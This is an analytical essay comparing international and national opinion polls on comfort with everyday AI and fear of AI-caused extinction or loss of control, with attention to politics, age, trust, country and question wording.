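Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), an article from a conservative US outlet, reports the answers of the 2,064 Americans. It found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. If the 12% average for "almost certainly" counts each country equally, the other five countries averaged about 11%, so Americans were unusually likely to choose the most extreme answer.

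These American answers are hard to reconcile with YouGov's. In 2026, 17% of Americans said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. All of them should name AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction, as should many of the 20% who saw a significant risk. But in 2025, at most 16% of people in any country YouGov surveyed named AI among the three.

American opinion may have changed a lot in the 13 months between the polls, or some people who choose "almost certainly" may be expressing alarm rather than making a forecast. Both are probably true to some extent, so the two polls together don't show a rise from one in eight to almost two in three.

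### Politics, trust and support for a pause

Blaze Media splits the American results by vote in the 2024 presidential election. 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters gave one of the three answers that indicate at least a moderate risk. If each group had about 650 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points, so the 11-point gap is probably real.

The gap came mostly from the answer "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. In both groups, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Politics therefore predicts moderate concern about extinction in the US better than it predicts near-certainty. The control test addresses whether politics predicts this concern only because Harris voters like AI less in general.

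Sex is another predictor worth checking. Men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries covered by Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. If a single attitude underlies both everyday acceptance of AI and concern about catastrophic risk, women in the Politico countries should also see a greater risk of extinction than men do.

Trust may affect fear of extinction differently from how it affects comfort with AI. Digi24, a Romanian news channel, reports that Public First asked people whether staff at AI companies believed their warnings that AI would kill everyone or issued them as marketing. In all six countries polled, people leaned toward thinking the warnings were sincere. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to call them marketing, and were also less worried.

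In Rice and Wu's data from 2019 and 2020, people who trusted business leaders were more favourable to AI. But when people inside AI companies give the warnings, those who trust the companies may be more frightened than those who think the companies exaggerate. Trust in business leaders could then increase both everyday acceptance and catastrophic concern, which would contradict the one-attitude account. The party difference is consistent with this, but Trump and Harris voters differ in many other ways. A better test would compare people who believed the warnings with those who didn't, and measure their general trust in business.

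Public First also asked whether AI development should pause. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK, and 31% to 40% preferred to continue. In the US, 48% wanted a pause and 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, so at least 15% saw such a risk without choosing a pause. That 15% could all have been among the 22% who said they didn't know.

The pause option combined the view that AI is already good enough with the view that further development should stop for now to reduce the risks. The separate-attitudes account allows people to be content with today's AI and cautious about what comes next. But someone who hates today's AI and wants a pause had no better option to choose, so we can't assume that all of the 45% to 51% who chose it hold both views.

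Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous could still oppose a pause because of national competition. In Canada and the UK, 53% said they would rather fall behind other countries in AI than give up safety, but almost half of Trump voters said the US shouldn't let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead means taking risks.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later, US-only poll released by Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. More people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives than expected the opposite. So the American public as a whole was negative about everyday AI and concerned about its long-term dangers, as the one-attitude account would predict. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people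 using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The 2023 poll found a smaller difference in the same direction.

### Fear of AI taking control

Public First had already run a larger survey that year, with more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Eight were advanced economies and seven were emerging ones: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. The results appeared in June 2026. GZERO Media notes that the firm has no connection with Public First Action, a political group backed by the AI company Anthropic.

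Just over a third of respondents named the development of AI among their biggest worries for the next five years, more than named immigration, energy security or rivalry between countries. The most common fears about AI included loss of human control over advanced systems, job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

If respondents described these scenarios in their own words, their answers are stronger evidence of worry than agreement with a ready-made statement, because nobody suggested the idea to them. But "taking control" is vague. It could refer to the kind of loss of control that matters for catastrophe, in which a computer system defeats every attempt to shut it down, or merely to an employer letting software decide who gets fired.

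South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports that more than 90% of respondents also believed AI would transform the world. Belief in AI's power could raise both everyday acceptance and concern about catastrophe, since people who think AI is mostly hype have little reason for hope or fear.

GZERO Media ranks countries by whether people expected AI to make society better or worse, which measures their general view of AI. The US and Canada had the most negative balance, followed by France, the UK and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. A similar ranking for fear of losing control would be more useful, particularly for the seven emerging economies. If Nigerians feared losing control as much as Americans did, despite being far more hopeful about AI's effect on society, that would seriously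 weaken the one-attitude account of national differences.

### Comfort in 2025 and fear in 2026

YouGov's 2025 survey covered all six countries in the Politico poll and asked about everyday attitudes to AI as well as extinction. Respondents in the English-speaking countries were consistently more negative about AI than those in the Western European ones. In Spain, the most positive country, 37% had a positive attitude to AI and 21% a negative one. In the UK and the US, 25% were positive and 38% to 39% negative.

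The table compares the six on YouGov's question about whether AI will bring more benefits than drawbacks, Public First's June question about society, and the Politico poll.

| Country | Expected more benefits than drawbacks (YouGov, August 2025) | Expected AI to make society worse (Public First, published June 2026) | Saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
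| Spain | 49% | Not surveyed | Lower, but over half |
| Germany | Between Spain and the English-speaking countries | Fifth most negative balance | Lower, but over half |
| France | Between Spain and the English-speaking countries | Third | Close to two-thirds |
| Canada | 25% to 28% | First or second | Close to two-thirds |
| UK | 25% to 28% | Fourth | Close to two-thirds |
| US | 25% to 28% | First or second | 63% |

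Five of the six countries fit the one-attitude account. People in the three English-speaking countries were less favourable to AI in 2025 and more afraid of extinction in 2026 than people in Spain and Germany. France is in the more favourable half on YouGov's question, but about the same share of people there feared extinction as in the English-speaking countries.

The countries' rankings are enough to show that the correlation between comfort and fear is negative, even without exact figures. On YouGov's question, Spain ranks highest for comfort, followed by France and Germany in some order, with Canada, the UK and the US in the last three places. Canada, France, the UK and the US take the top four places for fear of extinction. Across all the rankings consistent with these facts, the rank correlation is between −0.09 and −1, with an average of −0.6. The same method gave an average of 0.3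 for the 2023 poll, but that result depended on South Korea and Germany, and neither YouGov nor Politico included South Korea.

A correlation of −0.6 is still weak evidence with only six countries, where significance requires about −0.89. If comfort and fear were unrelated, there would be a one-in-five chance that the two least fearful countries were both among the three continental ones. The United States, Britain and Canada also share a language and much of their news, so they hardly count as three separate observations.

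France is a weaker exception to the one-attitude account than it first appears, because it may have ranked third on comfort and fourth on fear. The two rankings would then be perfectly reversed, as the account predicts. France is still unusual because its level of fear was close to that of countries where people liked AI much less.

France's ranking on everyday attitudes also depends on the poll. In Public First's June survey, the balance of opinion was more negative in France than in Britain or Germany. On this more recent measure, France is no longer an exception, and Germany is both the least negative and the least fearful of the five countries. French opinion may have soured between the two surveys, or people may judge AI's benefits and drawbacks differently from its effect on society as a whole. The June question is also more likely to pick up fear of catastrophe, since anyone who expects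 AI to destroy humanity presumably expects it to make society worse.

Some of the other answers to YouGov's survey suggest that people separate AI's practical benefits from its dangers. The public in every country surveyed, even Spain, thought that AI was having a negative effect on peace and security. Germans were unusually positive about two practical uses, transport and fighting crime. The share who thought AI was improving transport exceeded the share who thought it was making it worse by 43 points, compared with 8 to 26 points elsewhere. For fighting crime, the gap was 39 points, compared with 2 to 14 elsewhere. Perhaps Germans associate AI with machines that engineers have under control, but YouGov did not ask about that.

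Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the US-based Abundance Institute, offers another explanation of the Politico results in Digi24's report. He argues that most people have heard frightening stories about AI's future but haven't felt its benefits, and that this will change as they gain experience with AI. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had used AI rarely or not at all.

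Spain fits this explanation, since people there used AI more and feared it less. Germany doesn't, because Germans were also less afraid even though a third or more had little experience with AI. Like the one-attitude account, Chilson's argument also depends on a useful chatbot making a distant disaster seem less likely. Comparing frequent users with non-users in each country would be an easy way to test this.

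### Young people and the dangers of AI

The closest thing to recent data on catastrophic concern across many countries outside the West is GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*. GlobeScan, a research consultancy, surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 places in July and August 2025 and published the results for Generation Z, the youngest adults surveyed, in 2026. It asked respondents to rate possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", on a four-point scale from very serious to not at all serious.

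The question doesn't mention extinction. GlobeScan discusses the answers mainly in terms of jobs, and "dangers" could also mean fraud, fake videos or surveillance. The results measure fear of AI in general, which may or may not include fear of catastrophe.

In GlobeScan's survey, the share of young people who answered "very serious" ranged from 12% in Japan and Thailand to 40% in India and the US. In Ipsos's survey of all adults from a few months earlier, Stanford HAI found high optimism about AI in Indonesia and China and some of the lowest in Japan. With the US, which was both pessimistic and worried, these countries show every combination of high or low optimism and high or low worry.

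| | Few young people call AI's dangers "very serious" | Many young people call AI's dangers "very serious" |
|---|---|---|
| Public optimistic about AI products | China (13%) | Indonesia (39%) |
| Public not optimistic about AI products | Japan (12%) | United States (40%) |

The one-attitude account predicts only the Chinese and American combinations. Indonesians seem to find AI both attractive and dangerous, and the Japanese seem unmoved by its attractions or its dangers.

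Response style could explain the results in Indonesia and Japan, the two countries that contradict the one-attitude account. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with statements, and GlobeScan asked whether a problem was "very serious", the strongest of four answers. People who tend to agree and to choose strong answers would score high on both, as Indonesians did, and people who avoid strong answers would score low on both, as the Japanese did.

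GlobeScan's list of other global problems could help solve this. If young Indonesians called the average problem on the list "very serious" 55% of the time and young Japanese did so 20% of the time, AI's dangers would be 16 points below average in Indonesia and 8 points below average in Japan. Young Japanese would then rate AI as more serious, relative to other problems, than young Indonesians would. The 55% and 20% are invented, but GlobeScan's data should contain the real averages.

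China's results are harder to explain by response style, because Chinese respondents readily agreed with positive statements about AI but rarely called its dangers very serious. However, the one-attitude account predicts this pattern, so the pattern doesn't support the separate-attitudes account.

People in similar countries can expect big changes from AI and still differ in how much they fear it. More than 80% of people in both Thailand and Indonesia told Ipsos that AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years. Yet 12% of young Thais called AI's dangers very serious, compared with 39% of young Indonesians.

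In the four countries most positive about AI's effect on society in Public First's June survey (Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil), an average of 27.5% of young people had called AI's dangers very serious in GlobeScan's survey. In the five most negative (the US, Canada, France, the UK and Germany), the average was 27.8%. The second figure should be much higher if liking AI and fearing it were opposites.

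This comparison avoids relying on Ipsos's agree-or-disagree questions, but it sets GlobeScan's figures for young people against Public First's figures for its whole sample, and the two sets are almost a year apart. If respondents in India and Nigeria tend to choose strong answers, that could also have raised the first average and hidden a real difference. The comparison covers only four countries against five, and GlobeScan's figures vary by more than 20 points within each group.

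In the same survey, young people in France were the least likely among the six Politico countries to call AI's dangers very serious (18%, compared with 20% in Spain and 24% in Germany). Yet a year later, the French as a whole were clearly more afraid of extinction than the Spanish or Germans. Young French people may differ from older ones, or the word "dangers" may not have made them think of extinction.

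GlobeScan also covered South Korea, the country that agreed most in 2023 with making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Among young South Koreans, 21% called AI's dangers very serious, compared with 24% of young Germans, whose country had agreed least. South Korea's lead in 2023 therefore doesn't seem to have reflected general alarm about AI, at least among the young. It may have come from a more specific view about extinction or about what governments should do.

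Most of these differences are uncertain because the samples of young people were probably small. GlobeScan interviewed an average of about 970 people of all ages in each place. If a fifth to a quarter of them were young, each figure is based on roughly 200 to 240 answers, with a margin of error of five to seven points. The gap between Indonesia and China is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between South Korea and Germany could be.

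### National income and cultural scores

GlobeScan's 33 figures allow a rough test of two possible predictors, but only for fear of AI's dangers in general. The first is national income. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in high-income countries were more likely than people in middle-income countries to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. In GlobeScan's data, the average share of young people who called AI's dangers very serious was 24% across the 17 high-income places and 27% across the 16 others. This difference is in the opposite direction from Pew's and is small enough to be chance.

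Among poorer countries, the figure was 39% in South Africa and 34% in Kenya, but only 20% in Morocco and 19% in Vietnam. GlobeScan surveyed people online, and young Kenyans with internet access are probably more educated and urban than other young Kenyans. In Pew's data, more educated people in many middle-income countries were more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs, so an online sample could overstate worry about AI in those countries.

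Cultural scores predict concern about AI's dangers no better. South Korea, Japan and Mexico all score high on uncertainty avoidance, but the share of young people who called AI's dangers very serious was 21%, 12% and 33% respectively. The Netherlands and Canada usually have similarly high individualism scores, but their shares were 16% and 27%. These are selected cases, and a proper test would use all 33 places and correct for response style.

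Country-level answers to a question about extinction or loss of control are missing for countries such as Indonesia, India and Nigeria. YouGov and Politico together covered nine countries, all of them Western and rich. In such countries, comfort with AI and fear of extinction mostly varied in opposite directions. This pattern is least likely to hold where people are hopeful about AI and also call it dangerous, and nobody has published answers to the extinction question for most of those places.

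## Surveys in which the same people judge everyday and catastrophic AI

Two polls of different people can't show whether the people who like today's AI also fear an AI catastrophe, even if both polls cover the same country and measure the same predictor.

Suppose one survey finds that frequent use of AI has a correlation of *x* = 0.3 with comfort, and another finds that it has a correlation of *y* = −0.3 with fear of catastrophe. It is tempting to conclude that comfort and fear are opposites. But the two results only require the correlation *z* between comfort and fear to lie between

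*xy* − √((1 − *x*²)(1 − *y*²)) and *xy* + √((1 − *x*²)(1 − *y*²)),

which here means anywhere from −1 to 0.82. The most comfortable people could be the least fearful or among the most fearful.

The control test needs *z* too. Among people who are equally comfortable with AI, the correlation between use and fear is

(*y* − *xz*) / √((1 − *x*²)(1 − *z*²)).

If *z* is −0.8, this is about −0.10, so comfort accounts for most of the link between use and fear. If *z* is 0, it is −0.31, and comfort accounts for none of the link. Only a survey that asks the same people both questions can measure *z*.

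*z* is an average across people, so it can hide differences between groups. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) points out that the usual method, which predicts a single attitude from a list of variables, can't detect groups that combine their concerns about AI in different ways. If comfort with everyday AI went with less fear of catastrophe in half the population and more in the other half, the overall correlation would be close to zero.

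### What 1,100 Germans made of 71 statements

The survey in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) comes close to the right design. Its respondents were 1,100 German adults from an online panel, with a mix of ages, education and jobs meant to match the population. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI will do within ten years. They rated how likely each statement was to come true, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be and whether it was good or bad overall.

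The table shows average ratings for eight of the statements on a scale from −100 to +100. About 230 people rated each statement, so the risk averages have a margin of error of roughly 7 points.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 39 | 2 | 29 | 18 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
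| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 25 | 58 | −30 | −46 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | 39 | −30 | −43 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |

Germans rated loss of control slightly above the midpoint for likelihood and the destruction of humanity below it. Many of them evidently don't think the first leads to the second, at least within ten years. They rated loss of control almost the same as AI that decides whom to hire and fire, so they may have pictured something closer to AI making unaccountable decisions about people than to a machine that resists being switched off.

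Oddly, respondents rated 27 other statements as riskier than "destroys humanity", including one about AI writing the news. The average overall value for "destroys humanity" was −43 on a scale that starts at −100, so at least 28% of the people who rated it didn't choose the most negative answer. Some may have been careless. Others may have thought the idea too far-fetched to be worth a strong rating, although across all 71 statements likelihood was not significantly related to risk or overall value.

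The respondents did care about control as a policy goal. When asked for the main aim of AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision, and 13% chose transparency, the next most popular answer.

### Age and readiness among the Germans

Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's risk and benefit ratings over the 15 statements they rated. People who saw more risk saw much less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), which fits the one-attitude account. But respondents rated, on average, fewer than one of the three catastrophic statements at the bottom of the table, so this is mostly a finding about AI in general.

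Three variables were clearly related to both ratings. Technology readiness is willingness to adopt new technology, and AI readiness is a person's own estimate of how well they understand and can use AI.

| Predictor | Correlation with risk | Correlation with benefit | Risk divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.197 | −0.182 | −1.08 |
| Technology readiness | −0.152 | 0.233 | −0.65 |
| AI readiness | −0.175 | 0.274 | −0.64 |

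If both ratings came only from how much people like AI, the last column would show about the same number in every row. The numbers are similar for the two kinds of readiness but different for age, which is tied more closely to risk. A rough calculation suggests that chance would seldom produce a difference this large, so older Germans seem to see AI as risky for some reason beyond liking it less.

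The regressions show a similar pattern. When Brauner and colleagues held both kinds of readiness constant, age's relation to perceived benefit weakened by about 40%, but its relation to perceived risk weakened by only 20%. Women rated AI slightly lower overall than men, but this difference disappeared once readiness was held constant. Trust in other people was not significantly related to the ratings. Together, the variables explained only 6% of the variation in perceived risk and 10% in perceived benefit.

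Brauner and colleagues didn't run these regressions separately on the catastrophic statements, but they published their raw data, so somebody else could. Each person who rated "destroys humanity" also rated 14 other statements, so the data could show whether people who saw little benefit in those 14 saw more risk of destruction. With about 230 people, a correlation of 0.13 or more would be statistically significant. Comparing "destroys humanity" with one particular everyday statement would be much harder, because only about 46 people are likely to have rated both.

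Brauner told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that he did not know whether the negative ratings reflected German culture or the choice of topics.

### The same statements in Germany and China

In a smaller study, Brauner and colleagues put the 71 statements to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. They recruited participants through their own social networks, and most were young (median ages 25 and 28) and well educated.

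Averaged over all the statements, the Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (4 against 18) and more benefit (22 against 7), and their overall ratings were 32 points higher. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how likely they thought the statements were.

The next table compares everyday and catastrophic statements. A positive gap means that the German sample was more negative.

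| In ten years, AI... | Risk: China | Risk: Germany | Gap in risk | Value: China | Value: Germany | Gap in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | −30 | −33 | −3 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | −10 | 17 | 27 | 53 | 46 | 8 |
| independently drives automobiles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 36 | 10 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 7 | 70 | 64 | −4 | −67 | 63 |
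| considers humans as a threat | 6 | 41 | 35 | 2 | −70 | 73 |
| destroys humanity | 14 | −21 | −35 | −5 | −38 | 33 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 4 | 18 | 15 | 20 | −12 | 32 |

The two samples were much further apart on loss of control than on the everyday statements. On the destruction of humanity, the gap in overall value was about average, but the Chinese participants saw more risk, reversing the usual gap. Both samples thought it unlikely, the Chinese less so (−19 against −54). A general Chinese liking for AI would explain the gap on loss of control but not the answers on the destruction of humanity.

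Neither result is strong evidence. On average, about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese rated each statement, so a gap in risk has to reach nearly 50 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap on loss of control is that large, but the reversed gap on destruction isn't. With 71 statements, three or four gaps would be that large by chance even if the two publics were identical.

The ratings also depended heavily on who took part. Respondents in the larger German survey gave "destroys humanity" a risk rating of 42, while the small German sample gave it −21. Over all the statements, the average risk rating was 35 in the large sample and 18 in the small one. The two German groups differed from each other about as much as the small German group differed from the Chinese one. Age may explain part of the difference between the German groups, since the larger group's median age was 51 and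 older Germans saw more risk.

In Brauner and colleagues' survey, benefit mattered about twice as much as risk in the German ratings of overall value, while the two mattered almost equally in the Chinese ratings. Across the 71 statements, a 10-point rise in benefit went with a rise in value of about 7 points among the Germans and 5 among the Chinese, and a 10-point rise in risk went with a fall of 3 points among the Germans and 5 among the Chinese. Even for a statement with neutral risk and benefit, Chinese participants would give a value about 21 points higher, roughly two-thirds of the whole gap. Brauner and colleagues suspect that trust in government accounts for some of it.

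These regressions compare averages for statements, not people, so they don't show that a Chinese person who came to see AI as dangerous would turn against it more sharply than a German would. The ecological fallacy applies to statements as well as countries. Among individuals, the two samples look much more alike. People who saw more benefit in AI also gave it a higher overall value, about equally in both samples (correlations of 0.74 and 0.73). The correlations between perceived risk and overall value were −0.54 in China and −0.46 in Germany.

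### Students at two elite Chinese universities

In April 2024, Corvino and Li polled a larger Chinese sample of 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in the country. They published the results in *Survey* (2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. Of the students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7% disagreed. Men were somewhat more optimistic than women (83% against 76%).

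Only 17% of the students were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% were not. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human goals) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. This seems to fit the one-attitude account, but American adults also ranked AI last when asked a similar question a year earlier, so a low ranking isn't limited to people who like AI.

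In another question, about which AI risks concerned them most, existential risk received the second-most first choices, after surveillance. So the students considered extinction a fairly serious risk of AI, even though they didn't take AI seriously as a cause of extinction. Each ranking depends on the other options listed.

At least 65% of the students must have expected AI to do more good than harm while also wanting the Chinese government to regulate it, since 80% were optimistic and 85% wanted regulation. Similarly, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, so at least 15% must have been optimistic and supported a pause. The same calculation can't show whether any optimists worried about extinction, because the 17% who worried about a threat to humanity could all be among the 20% who weren't optimistic. Corvino and Li did not publish a cross-tabulation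 that would show this.

Corvino and Li warn that these students don't represent China as a whole. Respondents had to submit an ID from the messaging app WeChat to receive payment, so some may have given answers they thought the authorities would like. This would most affect answers about regulation, which the government favours, but enthusiasm for AI is also official policy. The phrase "transformative AI" had no natural Chinese translation, so Corvino and Li used "frontier AI" instead.

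Recruitment can also skew answers about catastrophe upward. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average probability of about 50% that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%.

### How American attitudes fitted together in 2023

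*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a Rethink Priorities poll, is the fullest published analysis of how the same people answer questions about everyday and catastrophic AI. Its results are now dated, because it surveyed its 2,444 US adults on a single day in April 2023, before the extinction statement was published and less than five months after ChatGPT was released.

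An estimated 28% worried at least a fair amount in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Twenty-two percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought so for the next ten years.

Elsey and Moss then predicted each person's daily worry from three other answers: whether AI would do more good or harm, how likely extinction was, and how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. With demographic variables and the other answers held constant, expecting more harm than good had the strongest relation to worry, followed by the belief that extinction was likely and then the belief that superhuman AI was likely.

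Belief in extinction added some information beyond the good-or-harm answer. Under the one-attitude account it should add little, because the belief is mostly a by-product of disliking AI. The result is only modest evidence for the separate-attitudes account, since a single question measures dislike imperfectly.

Elsey and Moss offer two explanations for the order. Losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, so it may cause more worry even among people who believe in both risks. Alternatively, answers to the good-or-harm question may reflect every kind of complaint about AI, including fear of extinction.

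Support for a pause in some AI research showed a similar pattern. It was higher among people who expected more harm, worried more or thought extinction more likely. People who clearly expected more good were especially likely to oppose a pause and, unlike the optimistic students in Beijing, were also more likely to oppose regulation. Fear of extinction was not reliably related to support for regulation.

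### When fear of catastrophe is the thing to predict

Studies that try to explain who fears AI often combine fear of catastrophe with other fears. For example, *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, a German study of social media use, calculates a fear score by averaging three items from the five-item ATAI scale: that AI will destroy humankind, that it will cause many job losses, and that the respondent fears it.

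The three items are correlated. The scale's reliability in that sample was 0.77, which implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between the items. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* the reliability was 0.66, which implies about 0.39. People who expect AI to destroy humankind therefore tend to have other fears about it. But with correlations of this size, someone could easily expect mass unemployment and no catastrophe, and a variable that predicts the combined score may predict only one part of it.

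Fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to replace more ordinary fears about AI. The University of Zurich reports that people in a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi remained alert to AI's present harms even when they encountered apocalyptic warnings.

*What's scaring people about AI?*, written by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans who rated their concern about 16 AI issues, including one close to loss of control. A regression on 12 variables, including age, income, education, politics, religiosity and knowledge of AI, explained 8% of the variation in respondents' average concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual had statistically significant, non-negligible effects, and both were small.

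One of the 16 issues was "ceding of more and more control to AIs", which ranked seventh. Travis M. found no correlation stronger than 0.15 between concern about it and any of the 12 variables. With 403 people, a true correlation of 0.2, about the size of the link between age and perceived risk in Germany, would have produced an observed correlation above 0.15 about five times in six. The result rules out strong demographic predictors but not weak ones. The description participants read was about gradual change, such as algorithms choosing what people watch, not a system that escapes.

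The next table sets these results beside the findings on everyday AI.

| Predictor | Everyday or general attitudes | Questions closer to catastrophe | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older age | More concern in many countries | Less belief in extinction (US, 2023); no clear link to ceding control (US, 2025) | Changes sign or vanishes |
| Being a woman | Less favourable in many countries | No clear link to ceding control (US, 2025) | Seems to vanish |
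| More education and income | Slightly more favourable | No clear link to ceding control (US, 2025) | Seems to vanish |
| Using AI more | Less concern | Less likely to see conscious AI as more dangerous | Carries over, in an indirect test |
| Knowing more about AI | Usually less concern | No clear link to ceding control (US, 2025); more concern among experts who know about safety | Vanishes or changes sign |
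| Trust in institutions | More favourable | Not tested in these surveys | Unknown |
| Optimism about science | More favourable | Not tested in these surveys | Unknown |

Age is the most informative row. Elsey and Moss found that the share of respondents who thought extinction from AI at all likely fell with age. Yet the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause, so they were not relaxed about AI. Older respondents were also much more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Someone who thinks AI is unpleasant but not very clever has good reason to want less of it, but no reason to expect it to take over. This is what the separate-attitudes account predicts, although the evidence comes from one country three years ago.

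Women, like older people, were less likely to expect AI to become more intelligent than humans and more likely to support a pause. In the 2025 survey, being a woman correlated weakly (0.17) with concern about autonomous weapons. Women's greater average concern about AI may therefore have more to do with weapons and other harms that people inflict using AI than with AI getting out of control.

Of the predictors of everyday AI acceptance, use of AI carries over best to views on catastrophic risk. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to agree that AI with conscious experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them. The regression controlled for age, gender, religiosity and politics, so they don't explain the result. The one-attitude account predicts a relation in this direction. Among AI researchers,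 however, use had no significant relation to that belief. The question also compares two kinds of future AI, so a person could think both deadly and still disagree that conscious AI would be more dangerous.

Knowledge is harder to classify, because people can know different things about AI. Brauner and colleagues put their 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts, who saw less risk and more benefit than the German public did. But in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who knew more about AI safety concepts were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among the experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (the problem of supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to check easily), 15% agreed that humans can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

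Experts who were already worried may have sought out the safety literature, so reading it may not have caused their worry. Still, knowing how to use AI and knowing how it might go wrong seem to be related to fear in opposite ways. Asking people how much they "know about AI" mixes the two kinds of knowledge, which could be why Travis M. found no relationship.

Political affiliation doesn't have a stable relation to concern about catastrophic AI risk. In 2023, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, and part of that gap probably arose because Republicans were less willing to name climate change. In October 2025, political views predicted neither average concern about AI nor concern about ceding control. By September 2026, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Because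 the relation changed within three years, it more likely reflects what politicians and the media are saying than any lasting value.

The biggest gap in these surveys is on trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in government, AI companies and AI itself, but it uses trust and perceived risk side by side to predict support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. That design can show whether people who fear AI support these policies, but not whether distrust makes people fearful.

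Cultural values measured in individuals are nearly as neglected. Brauner and colleagues cite O'Shaughnessy and others' *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* for the idea that individualism and scepticism about technology make people in Western countries more cautious about AI. That paper is about adopting and governing AI, and its conclusions may not apply to extinction risk. People who think technology never lives up to its promises would probably reject the idea of an AI catastrophe, as many older Americans did in 2023.

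## How question wording changes the measured level of concern

In polls taken between 2016 and 2026, the share of British adults concerned about an AI catastrophe ranged from 5% to about two-thirds. Opinion and the questions both changed over that decade, and the polls make it possible to partly separate their effects.

### One public, many questions

YouGov (2022) gave Britons a list of threats and asked them to pick up to three as "the most likely to cause human extinction". According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase*, 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in early 2022 and 17% in 2023.

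In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. After weighting the sample to match the adult population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI or robots, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

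In Public First polls reported by Dupont (2023), 70% thought AI at least as intelligent as a human would be dangerous. But when people chose three issues on which politicians should do more, only 4% picked regulating new technologies such as AI.

The table sets these results beside the British figures from other polls.

| Date | Source | What people were asked to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | YouGov | Choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | 5% chose robots or AI |
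| 2016 | YouGov | Say whether the government should plan for each threat | 27% wanted plans for robots or AI |
| Early 2022 | YouGov | Choose from a list | 7% chose robots or AI |
| Early 2023 | Public First | Say whether AI might cause a breakdown of civilisation within 50 years | 20% saw a real risk |
| 2023 | YouGov | Choose from a list | 17% chose robots or AI |
| 2023 | Dupont | Rate how safe or dangerous human-level AI would be | 70% said dangerous |
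| August–September 2023 | Dupont | Agree or disagree that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 48% agreed |
| October 2023 | Deltapoll | Say how worried they were about losing control of AI | 61% were fairly or very worried |
| July–August 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Name three likely causes of extinction, unprompted | 9% named AI |
| September 2026 | Public First for Politico | Rate the risk that AI will destroy humanity | Close to two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk |

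### Form and time

YouGov kept the form of its list question the same, so the results show the effect of time. The share choosing AI rose by 12 points in seven years, and ten of those points came in the 15 months after February 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. News can change such answers quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that the share choosing nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61%, while the shares for other threats barely changed.

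Polls from the same year gave different results depending on how the question was worded. In 2016, 5% of Britons thought AI was one of the likeliest causes of extinction, but 27% wanted the government to prepare for it. In 2023, 17% named AI as one of the likeliest causes, 48% agreed with a statement calling the risk a priority, and 61% were worried about losing control of AI.

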